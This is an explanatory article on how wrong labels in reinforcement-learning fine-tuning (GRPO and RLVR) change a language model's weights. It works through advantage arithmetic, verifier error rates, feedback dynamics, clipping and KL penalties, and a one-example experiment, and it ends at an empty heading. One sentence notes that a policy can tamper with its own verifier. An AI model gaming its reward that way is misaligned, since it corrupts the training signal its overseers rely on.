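# Label noise in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: how one wrong label can change a language model's behaviour

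## What labels do in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program or a person scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores depend on labels, which may be stored answers to maths problems, sets of tests for code, or verdicts that one response is better than another. Some of these labels are wrong. Researchers call such mistakes label noise, and the noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong.

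Maths and programming are well suited to automatic scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier compares each response with a reference answer, or runs it against tests, and returns a reward, usually 1 or 0. The verifier can be a simple program or another language model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, the term RLVR came from Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with its R1 model.

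### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for RLVR. GRPO treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and the reference answer is 210. The policy writes a group of eight responses, called rollouts, to this prompt. (Shao and colleagues sampled 64.) Each rollout normally contains some working, then a final answer in a fixed format so that a program can find it. The verifier extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches 210 and 0 otherwise. Suppose two rollouts reach 210 and six do not.

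GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all $G$ rewards. The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better or worse rollout $i$ did than the group average, in standard deviations. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the two correct rollouts gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the six others gets about −0.58.

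The algorithm then updates the weights. For every token (a word or fragment of a word) in every rollout, it finds the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely, and multiplies that direction by the rollout's advantage. The update therefore makes the rollout's text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so if a rollout reaches 210 by luck after some bad arithmetic, the update reinforces the bad arithmetic too. The updated policy then writes rollouts for the next batch of prompts.

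If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt have no effect on the weights. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If only one of the eight gets a reward, its advantage is about 2.65. A reward therefore has more weight when only one rollout gets it than when several do, whether or not the rollout deserved it. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes this as a bias towards prompts on which nearly all the rollouts get the same reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this bias by not dividing by the standard deviation, but it gives less weight to hard problems that the policy has only just begun to solve.

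Training runs usually surround this core with one or more restraints. Clipping limits how far a single batch of rollouts can move the policy. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and the probability it had when the policy wrote the rollout. Once that ratio has moved past a set bound in the direction the advantage favours, often around 20 per cent, the token stops contributing to the update. (Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch. At that point the ratio is still exactly 1, so clipping had nothing to do.)

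The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty pulls the policy back towards a frozen earlier copy of itself. It measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from the copy's, and subtracts a multiple of that distance from the quantity the training maximises. Some later recipes leave it out. An entropy bonus, which the *DeepSeekMath* objective lacks, keeps the rollouts varied by favouring policies that spread their probability over many possible next tokens. Neither term depends on the label, and both can change the weights even when every rollout in a group has the same reward.

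### Marking text and copying text

In supervised fine-tuning, the label is itself a text, such as a worked solution, and training raises the probability of each token in it. If the solution is wrong, the model learns to write it. In RLVR, the reference answer is used only to grade text that the policy wrote itself.

Shao and colleagues express supervised fine-tuning and GRPO in one formula, as a sum of weighted updates to the probabilities of individual tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the tokens come from the dataset and every weight is +1. In GRPO, the tokens come from the current policy and the weight is essentially the advantage, which can be large or small, positive or negative. A label in reinforcement learning can therefore favour or disfavour only what the policy already writes at least some of the time.

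Researchers disagree about how much new ability this can produce. Shao and colleagues found that their training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was right. They took this to mean that the training mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. But Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the chance of at least one right sample did rise when they trained a different maths model on clean labels.

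Many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no reference answer to check a response against. The usual label is then a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which is better. A person judges the responses or, more cheaply, another language model is instructed to do so. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs to give any response a numerical score, and then train the policy to score highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Annotators often rate responses on a scale of 1 to 5, but according to the RLHF Book most developers keep only the direction of the preference. The dataset then doesn't show whether a preference was narrow or obvious, or whether a wrong label was a close call or a glaring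 mistake.

### Where wrong labels come from

A label can be wrong because the reference answer is false or is only one of several valid answers. Even when the reference answer is correct, extraction can fail if the policy puts its final answer somewhere the program doesn't check. The verifier can also fail to match two correctly extracted answers that are equivalent. For example, a rule-based checker may reject 45° when the reference answer is π/4. For code, the tests may cover so few cases that a faulty program passes. In preference data, errors can come from the judge, human or machine. One widely copied prompt for AI judges tells them to ignore the order and length of the two responses, since both can sway them.

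Gupta and Joshi add that wrong labels can also enter RLVR when a policy tampers with its own verifier, though this is closer to cheating than to mislabelling.

If the reference answer is wrong, the grader marks every correct rollout for that prompt as incorrect, each time the prompt comes up. An error in extracting or comparing answers affects only the rollouts that use particular wording or notation.

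A false positive is a reward given to a bad response, and a false negative is a reward withheld from a good one. The false-positive rate is the share of bad responses that get a reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of good responses that don't get one. One wrong reference answer can produce both kinds of error. If the stored sum in the earlier example were 190, a rollout ending in the correct sum, 210, would get no reward, and one ending in 190 would get a reward.

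Errors can also be random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is actually correct, and not on anything else about the prompt or response. A verifier that flips each reward with a probability of 20% makes random errors, and its error rates stay the same throughout training. Systematic errors depend on other features of the prompt or response. For example, a verifier might reward any wrong answer that is close to the right one, or any response that contains a certain keyword. The rates of these errors can change during training because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

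Most real label errors are systematic, but much of the theory assumes random ones because they are easier to analyse. Zhu and Kang point out that a rule-based verifier is deterministic, so it repeats any mistake it makes on a given answer. Even if wrong reference answers are spread across prompts at random, the policy's rollouts are graded against the same wrong answer every time the prompt is used, so the errors within a group of rollouts are far from independent.

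### How often labels are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collect many published error rates. The original studies calculated these rates with different denominators, and some are more reliable than others.

The survey's figure for defective reference answers in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, is 11 per cent. It comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which compared the official solutions with the researchers' own and found 18 defects. Ten official solutions had faulty logic (one of them rejects 31 December 1999 as a date), five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were merely slow, so not all of the 11 per cent would produce a wrong mark.

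The survey's figure of about 20 per cent for PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of maths solutions, has weaker support. It comes from *DeepSeekMath*, which cites a comment on the dataset's GitHub page in a footnote. The figure is therefore hearsay, though it could well be right.

Earlier researchers had built a maths dataset of deliberately wrong labels from model answers that failed to match the reference answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked it using GPT-5 Pro and manual inspection, and found that 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were right. By their count, 9.0 per cent of the dataset had incomplete reference answers. Both figures cover only answers that had failed to match, so the error rate across all reference answers is probably lower. But in a sample of database-query problems, they had to correct more than half.

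Wrong labels also cluster. *RREDCoT* (2026) gives an error rate of 15, presumably per cent, for a maths training set descended from a collection called open-rs. Almost all the questions that looked easy but were tagged "Hard" and had no worked solution had wrong labels. A question can seem hard just because its answer key is wrong, so developers who select hard questions for training, as many do, may also be selecting for wrong labels.

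The best-documented fault of rule-based verifiers is that they reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular verifiers on a strong open model's answers to questions from four maths training sets. They used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard, after checking that these agreed closely with human ones. When a verifier accepted an answer, it was right about 99 per cent of the time or more. But the verifiers accepted only 78 to 95 per cent of the correct answers, depending on the verifier and the dataset, and only 35 to 58 per cent on general-science questions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer, so these figures don't account for any mistakes in the answer key.

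*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger figure, 38.5 per cent, which is the share of one verifier's rejections that were mistaken. Of 226,000 responses the verifier had marked wrong, 87,000 were correct. The abstract presents the figure as a share of all the model's responses, but the researchers had sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, about a million in all, so the mistaken rejections were less than a tenth of the total. The share was higher during training, where false negatives made up about 20 per cent of rollouts on average. However, that run used problems chosen for their low pass rates, and a problem whose correct answers are wrongly rejected will tend to have a low pass rate.

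Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop. Four verifier configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites. The lowest figure and one of 79.9 per cent came from the same software library with different settings. These rates do not carry over to training, since models do not produce such variants in the same proportions, but they show how much acceptance rates can depend on settings that papers seldom report. Xin also found an exception to the rule that rule-based verifiers rarely accept wrong answers. One such verifier allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the value was lower.

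Zhu and Kang think that verifier errors are mostly fixable engineering problems and that wrong annotations are the lasting difficulty. Xin's results partly support this, since spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures in one configuration. However, Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the answer, which no short list of formatting rules will fix.

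### One wrong label alone, and one among thousands

Error rates like these describe datasets with many wrong labels and don't measure the effect of a single one. The claim that one wrong label can change a model's behaviour has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

A single wrong label can change a model when it is the only label in the training set. In one-example training, every rollout in every step answers the same prompt and is graded against the same label. If that label is wrong, the noise rate is 100 per cent and the data contains no correct label to counteract it.

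The other claim is that a wrong label can change a model even when it sits among thousands of correct ones. In a typical set-up, Zhu and Kang trained for three passes over 12,769 problems in batches of 64. A single wrong label in such a run would appear in 3 of about 600 batches, each time alongside 63 other problems. Evidence for the first claim does not support this one. Experiments that mix 10 per cent of wrong labels into a large dataset don't settle it either, because 10 per cent of a dataset the size of Zhu and Kang's is well over a thousand labels.

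## How a wrong label becomes a weight update

GRPO adjusts the weights using rewards alone, regardless of whether they were deserved. The mathematics of training on correct labels therefore also applies to wrong ones, if "correct" is taken to mean "rewarded". A wrong label can reverse the update for its prompt, cancel it, or do something in between, depending on what the policy generates.

### Reversing the marks

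Suppose a prompt asks whether 1,001 is a prime number. It isn't (it equals 7 × 11 × 13), but the reference answer is "yes". Every rollout ends in yes or no, so the wrong label turns each reward $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$. The group's mean reward $\bar r$ becomes $1 - \bar r$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ stays the same, because swapping zeros and ones doesn't alter how spread out they are. The new advantage of rollout $i$ is

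$$A_i' = \frac{(1 - r_i) - (1 - \bar r)}{\sigma} = -\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma} = -A_i$$

If six of eight rollouts correctly end in "no", the right label gives those six an advantage of +0.58 each and the other two −1.73 each. The wrong label reverses the signs, giving the six −0.58 and the two +1.73, so the update is the same size but in the opposite direction.

The same result follows from a formula that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove for the update from a single prompt:

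$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $k$ is the number of rewarded rollouts in a group of $G$. Each rollout has a direction in which moving the weights makes that rollout more likely. The term $\bar s_+$ is the average of these directions over the rewarded rollouts, and $\bar s_-$ is the average over the rest. Reversing the marks swaps the two averages and replaces $k$ with $G-k$, which leaves $\sigma$ unchanged. The formula holds for rewards of 0 or 1 and for the first update on a batch, and it leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

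Only the part of the update that comes from the label is reversed, because the KL and entropy terms do not depend on the label. The reversal is also slightly inexact if a rollout ends before giving an answer, because that rollout gets no reward under either label.

A verifier that misjudges one rollout does less damage than a wrong reference answer. In the earlier example, two of the eight rollouts were correct, and each of those two had an advantage of +1.73. If the verifier rejects one of them, its advantage drops to −0.38 and the other's rises to +2.65. The update then discourages one correct rollout, but the only rollout it reinforces is still correct.

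### When no rollout matches

Most maths problems have many possible wrong answers. Suppose a typing error changed the correct sum in the earlier example from 210 to 2010 in the dataset. If none of the eight rollouts ends in 2010, every advantage is zero and the label contributes nothing to the update. Only the KL and entropy terms, and any movement the optimiser carries over from earlier batches, can still change the weights. Training loses the update that the correct label would have produced.

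*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy can produce a rollout that matches it, and inactive if the probability of a match is exactly zero. But a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any string, so in practice whether a label is active depends on the number of rollouts as well as on the policy.

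Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common even when the labels are right. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 maths problems, each with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved it in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44 per cent of groups of eight attempts would get identical rewards. A prompt that produces no update is therefore weak evidence of a wrong label.

To compare the harm from active and inactive labels, Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 maths problems and replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the reference answers. For inactive noise, they substituted strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they took wrong answers from the model's own output during training, because nobody knows beforehand which wrong answers will appear among the rollouts.

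At a noise rate of 10 per cent, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 44.5 per cent with inactive labels and 38.2 per cent with active ones. The gap was under two points at noise rates of 30 to 70 per cent. At 90 per cent, accuracy was 36.2 per cent with inactive labels but only 21.7 per cent with active ones, which is below the 24.8 per cent that the model scored before training. On three benchmarks outside competition maths, accuracy was four to eight points lower with active labels than with inactive ones at noise rates up to 70 per cent.

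The direction matches the algebra, but the sizes are erratic and the scores have no error bars. The active labels were also unusual in that the wrong label for a problem could apparently change during training, whereas a real reference answer stays fixed and can reward the same mistake repeatedly.

### When one rollout in eight matches

A reference answer of 190 is more dangerous than one of 2010. It is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 19, so a policy that stops one number too early will produce it. Suppose one of eight rollouts makes this slip and the other seven end in 210. With 190 as the label, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, or about 0.33. The advantages are

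$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.33} \approx +2.65 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.33} \approx -0.38$$

The rollout with the slip gets +2.65, and each of the seven correct rollouts gets −0.38. With the right label, the rollout with the slip would have got −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The wrong label exactly reverses the update because only two answers appear in this group, as they would for a yes-or-no question.

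The factor $\sigma$ is about 0.33 in both cases, so a wrong label that one rollout matches moves the weights as far as a correct label that seven rollouts match. GRPO balances the rewarded and unrewarded sides of a group whatever their sizes, so the seven correct rollouts don't outweigh the wrong one. The largest possible $\sigma$, for a group that splits four against four, is only 0.5.

The reversal is incomplete if the group contains other mistakes. Suppose five rollouts end in 210, one in 190 and two in other wrong answers. The right label gives each 210 an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the three mistakes −1.29. The wrong label gives the 190 an advantage of +2.65 and every other rollout −0.38. The two other wrong answers become less likely under either label, so the update from the wrong label is still partly correct.

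In larger groups, a single match gets a larger advantage, equal to $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 7.9 in a group of 64. But its weight in the whole update shrinks, because $\sigma$ for a single match falls from 0.33 in a group of 8 to 0.12 in a group of 64.

### How likely a match is

Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout ends in the wrong reference answer. A group of $G$ rollouts contains no match with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of any signal from the label is

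$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

(If every rollout matches, the advantages are zero again, so strictly one should also subtract $p^G$. For the values below, that makes no visible difference.)

| Probability $p$ of the wrong answer | One group of 8 | Three groups of 8 | One group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 21.4% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 92.0% | 99.9% |

The column for three groups corresponds to a run that passes through the dataset three times, assuming $p$ stays the same between passes. In such a run, a wrong reference answer that reflects a common mistake will probably have an effect, while a typing error that produces an outlandish number probably won't. Wrong labels written by another language model may be more likely to have an effect than typing errors, because the policy is more likely to make the same mistakes.

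In one-example training, by contrast, a wrong answer with a probability of only 0.001 has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of being sampled at least once in 1,000 steps with groups of eight, even if its probability never rises.

### Feedback

When a rollout matches the wrong label, the update makes that rollout more likely, which makes further matches more likely. If $p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the chance of at least one match in a group of eight rollouts rises from 7.7 to 14.9 per cent.

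Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe this process with an equation. They treat each prompt as a choice between a few recurring ways of answering it. In the simplest case there are only two answers, and the verifier always rewards one of them. The probability $p$ of the rewarded answer then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time. The exponent combines two effects. The size of the GRPO update contributes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The other factor, $p(1-p)$, arises because a language model turns internal scores into probabilities, and a given change in score moves a probability near 0 or 1 much less than one near a half.

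Growth from a low starting point is therefore slow at first and then speeds up. It is about 27 times faster at $p = 0.1$ than at $p = 0.01$, and fastest at $p = 0.5$. Solving the equation shows that, compared with an answer starting at 10 per cent, one starting at 1 per cent takes 3.7 times as long to reach 50 per cent, and one starting at 0.1 per cent takes about 12 times as long.

The equation describes the average effect of very large groups. Small groups start even more slowly because most of them contain no match. Bay and Yearick calculate that when $p$ is 0.05, a group of eight produces on average 54 per cent of the update that a very large group would.

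An answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, both in this model and in the theory of GRPO with a KL penalty in Mroueh (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Mroueh proved that, in an idealised version of the algorithm, the probability of success settles above its starting value whenever that value is neither 0 nor 1. The paper presents this as good news, which it is when the label is correct, but "success" in the proof means only a reward of 1, so the theorem also implies that GRPO raises the probability of a wrong reference answer.

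In the model of Rad and colleagues, the most common unrewarded answers lose probability fastest, even in proportion to their current probability, so the probabilities of the unrewarded answers become more equal. When the label is correct, the policy's most common mistakes therefore shrink fastest. But if the label is wrong and the policy usually gets the problem right, the correct answer is the most common unrewarded one, so it loses probability fastest.

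Both models treat each prompt separately. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on other problems can raise or lower $p$ without any match. This matters most for a wrong label in a large dataset. If the prompt comes up three times in a run, the feedback can act at most three times, with hundreds of updates from other prompts in between. In one-example training, it can act at every step.

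### Prompt weighting and Dr. GRPO

In a large group, $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is again the probability of a reward, deserved or not. GRPO gives a prompt this weight, which *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also derives.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the single match in the group of eight gets an advantage of +0.875 instead of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.125 instead of −0.38. The prompt's weight becomes $\sigma^2$, or about $p(1-p)$.

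The change mainly affects labels that the policy rarely matches. Compared with a prompt on which half the rollouts get a reward, a prompt with $p = 0.01$ has 20 per cent of the weight under GRPO and 4 per cent under Dr. GRPO. With $p = 0.1$, the figures are 60 and 36 per cent. Dr. GRPO therefore reduces the average effect of a wrong answer that the policy seldom gives. It does not change the signs, so reversed marks still reverse the update. A label that no rollout matches still has no effect.

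When nearly all of a prompt's rollouts get the same reward, GRPO gives that prompt more weight than Dr. GRPO does, but less than it gives a prompt whose rewards are evenly split. Descriptions of the weighting can therefore seem contradictory: the RLHF Book and others say that GRPO favours such prompts, by comparison with Dr. GRPO, whereas Li and colleagues complain that it neglects them, by comparison with evenly split ones.

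Li and colleagues want to remove the weighting, and doing so sped up learning in their test with a small model. They did not test the change on wrong labels. By the same algebra, a prompt where only one answer matches the label would then count as much as one where half the answers do, so removing the weighting would probably make a rarely matched wrong label more harmful.

Updates also arrive unevenly, which an average weight does not show. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable on very easy or very hard prompts. With $p = 0.01$ and groups of eight, about 92 per cent of groups contribute nothing, and nearly all the rest contain a single match with an advantage of 2.65. The average weight is low, but the update from a single-match group is two-thirds as large as the largest possible one.

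DAPO, another popular variant, saves computing time by discarding groups in which all the rewards are equal and sampling other prompts to replace them. It is a poor defence against wrong labels, because it discards a wrong label when no rollout matches it but keeps the label when only some do.

Experiments with many wrong labels are consistent with this. Zhu and Kang trained models on noisy data with Dr. GRPO, DAPO and three other variants, and none did noticeably better than plain GRPO. On problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, accuracy showed signs of collapse after 400 steps with both GRPO and the variants, but kept improving when the labels were clean. These runs can't isolate the effect of a single label, but they give no reason to think that a better normalisation would remove it.

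### Group weighting and the optimiser

The explanation so far has weighted each rollout only by its advantage. Standard GRPO also divides a rollout's contribution by its length, and the optimiser transforms the combined gradient before changing any weights. Either step could enlarge the effect of a rare label. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) examine both steps in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, a theoretical paper from the July 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The paper covers ten GRPO-type methods.

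Their result on group weighting concerns words that several rollouts share, usually at the beginning. If all eight rollouts open with the same phrase and count equally, the phrase gets no net push, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Dividing by length upsets this balance. Suppose the single rollout that matches the wrong label is 100 tokens long and the other seven are 400 tokens each. The push on each opening token is then proportional to

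$$\frac{2.65}{100} - \frac{7 \times 0.38}{400} \approx +0.02$$

and the shared phrase becomes more likely, although it had nothing to do with the answer. If the matching rollout is the long one and the others are short, the sign changes and the phrase becomes less likely. A wrong label can thus have side effects on length and style, but so can a correct one. The bias depends on the rollouts within one group and has nothing to do with how rare a label is in the dataset. Dr. GRPO drops the division by length as well, and with it this particular imbalance.

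AdamW, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a weight whose gradients are consistently small still moves by a reasonable amount. Fontana and colleagues show that, as a result, multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the updates essentially unchanged if there is no KL penalty. With a penalty, the scale matters because larger rewards have more influence relative to the penalty.

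AdamW's rescaling doesn't make a rare label's update larger. If one prompt in a batch of 64 has a wrong label, AdamW receives one combined gradient for the whole batch. For each weight, it divides the wrong label's share of that gradient by the same number as the shares from the 63 correct labels.

AdamW may create an exception, which the ACL paper does not study, because it rescales each weight's update separately. If a weight received almost no gradient from any other prompt, even a small gradient from the wrong label could move it by a full-sized step. This is probably unusual, because most prompts use most of a language model's weights, but the paper's theorems don't rule it out.

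In one-example training, all the gradients come from the same label. If they are small but steady, AdamW enlarges them to roughly the normal step size, so a weak signal can move the weights almost as fast as a strong one. This helps to explain how a single prompt could have a large effect when it is the whole dataset. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a prompt that shares its batches with thousands of others.

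The running average of the gradient, known as momentum, also delays part of a wrong label's effect. With a typical setting, a tenth of a batch's gradient enters the average at once, and its influence then fades by a tenth at each further update. A wrong label therefore keeps moving the weights for many updates after its batch, though momentum doesn't increase the total effect if the second running average stays roughly constant.

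### What clipping and the KL penalty can limit

Clipping usually bounds the relative change in each token's probability at about 20 per cent. This keeps a single wrong reward from changing the policy drastically all at once, at least when the algorithm makes several updates on the same batch.

The clipping limit applies to each token rather than to the whole answer, so if ten tokens in a rollout each become 20 per cent more likely, the whole rollout becomes about six times as likely. Momentum weakens the limit further because it keeps moving the weights after clipping has removed the gradient. Fontana and colleagues calculate that the first step after the gradient is removed can still be about 92 per cent as large as the one before, and the fifth about two-thirds as large.

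The clipping limit also resets with every batch. A token that begins at a probability of 1 per cent and grows by the full 20 per cent each time passes 50 per cent after 22 batches. That takes 22 steps in one-example training, but in a large dataset, where each prompt comes up once per pass, it would take 22 passes, far more than most runs make. Rad and colleagues similarly conclude from their equations that, when the learning rate is small, clipping has no first-order effect on the direction or speed of the drift towards the rewarded answer.

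The KL penalty doesn't start afresh, because it always measures the distance from the same frozen copy of the policy. It can therefore stop the drift altogether at some point, and Mroueh's theory gives an estimate of where. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the probability of the rewarded answer under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. After each round of idealised training, the odds of the rewarded answer are

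$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})}}\right)$$

This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The process settles when the old and new probabilities are equal. If $\beta$ is 5, a wrong answer that starts at 1 per cent settles at about 3 per cent. The square root is never more than a half, so the odds always grow by a factor of at least $e^{2/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that factor is nearly 500 million, and the wrong answer ends up with almost all the probability.

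Mroueh used a $\beta$ of 0.1 in an experiment where one pass over a set of school maths problems raised a small model's success rate on test problems from 21 to 37.5 per cent, which is still far from certainty. The formula assumes that each round finds the best possible policy under the penalty and that nothing limits how fast the weights can change, so it predicts where training would end but not how long it would take. In a short run, the small number of steps may protect the policy more than a weak penalty does.

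A stronger penalty would hold back a wrong answer and a correct one equally if both had the same starting probability. Rad and colleagues find that under a consistently misleading reward, any penalty above zero keeps the policy's probability of giving the wrong answer below 100%. That probability still settles above its starting value, and it settles closer to that value only as the penalty grows.

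## Experiments that train on a single example

When a model trains on one example, no other examples can dilute a wrong label, so the effects that the algebra predicts should be easiest to see. The best-known experiment, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), began as a study of how little data RLVR needs. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem about wind pressure. They then changed the problem's label and trained the model again.

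### One problem about wind pressure

In the problem, the pressure $P$ of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area $A$ and to the cube of the wind's speed $V$, so $P = kAV^3$ for some constant $k$. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds. The task is to find the wind speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The first set of figures gives $k = 1/256$, so $V^3 = 2{,}048$ and $V \approx 12.70$. The reference answer in the dataset is 12.8, so the label in the main experiment was slightly wrong.

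Wang and colleagues found this problem by training the model on 1,209 maths problems for 500 steps and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied between passes. The wind problem ranked first, though it isn't especially hard. Of 128 responses from the untrained model, 57.8 per cent ended in 12.7 or 12.70, 6.3 per cent in 12.8 and 6.3 per cent in 13. Most responses correctly reduced the problem to the cube root of 2,048, and any errors they made were in the last step, where the answers included 4 and 10.95.

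The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight rollouts for each copy, giving 1,024 rollouts per step. They trained for up to 2,000 steps. The training objective combined the rewards with an entropy bonus, weight decay (which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update) and a KL penalty with a strength of 0.001. By Mroueh's formula, a penalty that weak sets no practical limit on the drift towards a rewarded answer, and adding it made no clear difference in this experiment.

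Training on the wind problem alone raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 per cent to about 74 per cent. Training on all 1,209 problems gave a similar peak of 75.2 per cent, and training on a single geometry problem with an accurate label gave 74.4 per cent. Average accuracy across six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6 per cent to 35.0 per cent with the wind problem and to 35.9 per cent with the full set.

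Training on the label 12.8 quickly changed the model's answer to the wind problem. The model had given that answer about one time in sixteen, but before step 100 it was giving it in nearly every rollout. Performance on other problems kept improving, by another 3.4 points on average between steps 100 and 1,540. There was still a learning signal because the entropy bonus kept producing an occasional mismatch, and a lone failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65. By step 1,860, the rollouts on the wind problem had become a jumble of words from several languages with the calculation buried inside, but the model's solutions to test problems were still readable.

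### Four labels for the same problem

Wang and colleagues compared the stored answer with the more accurate 12.7, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, and a wrong answer that it never gives. They also trained without any reward, leaving only the terms that don't depend on the label. The scores below are percentages.

| Label | Did rollouts come to match it? | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
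| 12.8 (stored answer) | Yes | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7 (correct to one decimal place) | Yes | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4 (wrong but reachable) | Yes | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| 929725 (wrong and unreachable) | No | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| None: entropy bonus, KL penalty and weight decay | – | 65.4 | 7.1 |
| None: entropy bonus alone | – | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Untrained model | – | 36.0 | 6.7 |

The small error in 12.8 had no measurable cost. The likely reason is that a rollout can hardly end in 12.8 without doing almost everything right. Suppose that, early in training, a group of eight contains five rollouts that end in 12.7, one that ends in 12.8 and two that go badly wrong. With 12.8 as the label, the single match gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The update makes the correct answer, 12.7, less likely. But six of the rollouts set up the equation properly and found roughly the right cube root, and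 the net push on the method they share is

$$2.65 - 5 \times 0.38 \approx +0.76$$

The update therefore reinforces a sound method while discouraging the correct final digit. (This ignores differences in length between the rollouts.)

If the label is 4 and one of the two bad rollouts ends in 4, each of the six sound rollouts gets −0.38, so the net push on their method is about −2.27. Over many steps, the policy learns to finish with 4, either through faulty working or by writing an answer that doesn't follow from its working. Wang and colleagues do not report which happened.

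The label 929725 never earns a reward, so it contributes no gradient, and training should go much as it would with no label. (The paper's text gives the label as 9292725, which the model would be just as unlikely to produce.) The fairest comparison is the run that dropped the reward but kept the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and weight decay. The two runs differ by one point on MATH500, or five problems, which is good support for this reasoning.

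With 4 as the label, the model solved 37 fewer MATH500 problems than with 929725, and 42 fewer than in the run without a reward. So a wrong label that the policy could match led to a worse result than no label, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' later comparison of active and inactive labels. The model trained with 4 as the label still solved 105 more problems than before training.

The AIME 2024 scores are too close together to confirm the lower part of the ranking. Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark's 30 problems eight times each, for a total of 240 attempts. The model got 22 right with the label 4, 23 with 929725 and 21 with the entropy bonus alone. It did clearly better with the two nearly correct labels, which produced 42 and 43 correct attempts.

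### Peak scores and answer format

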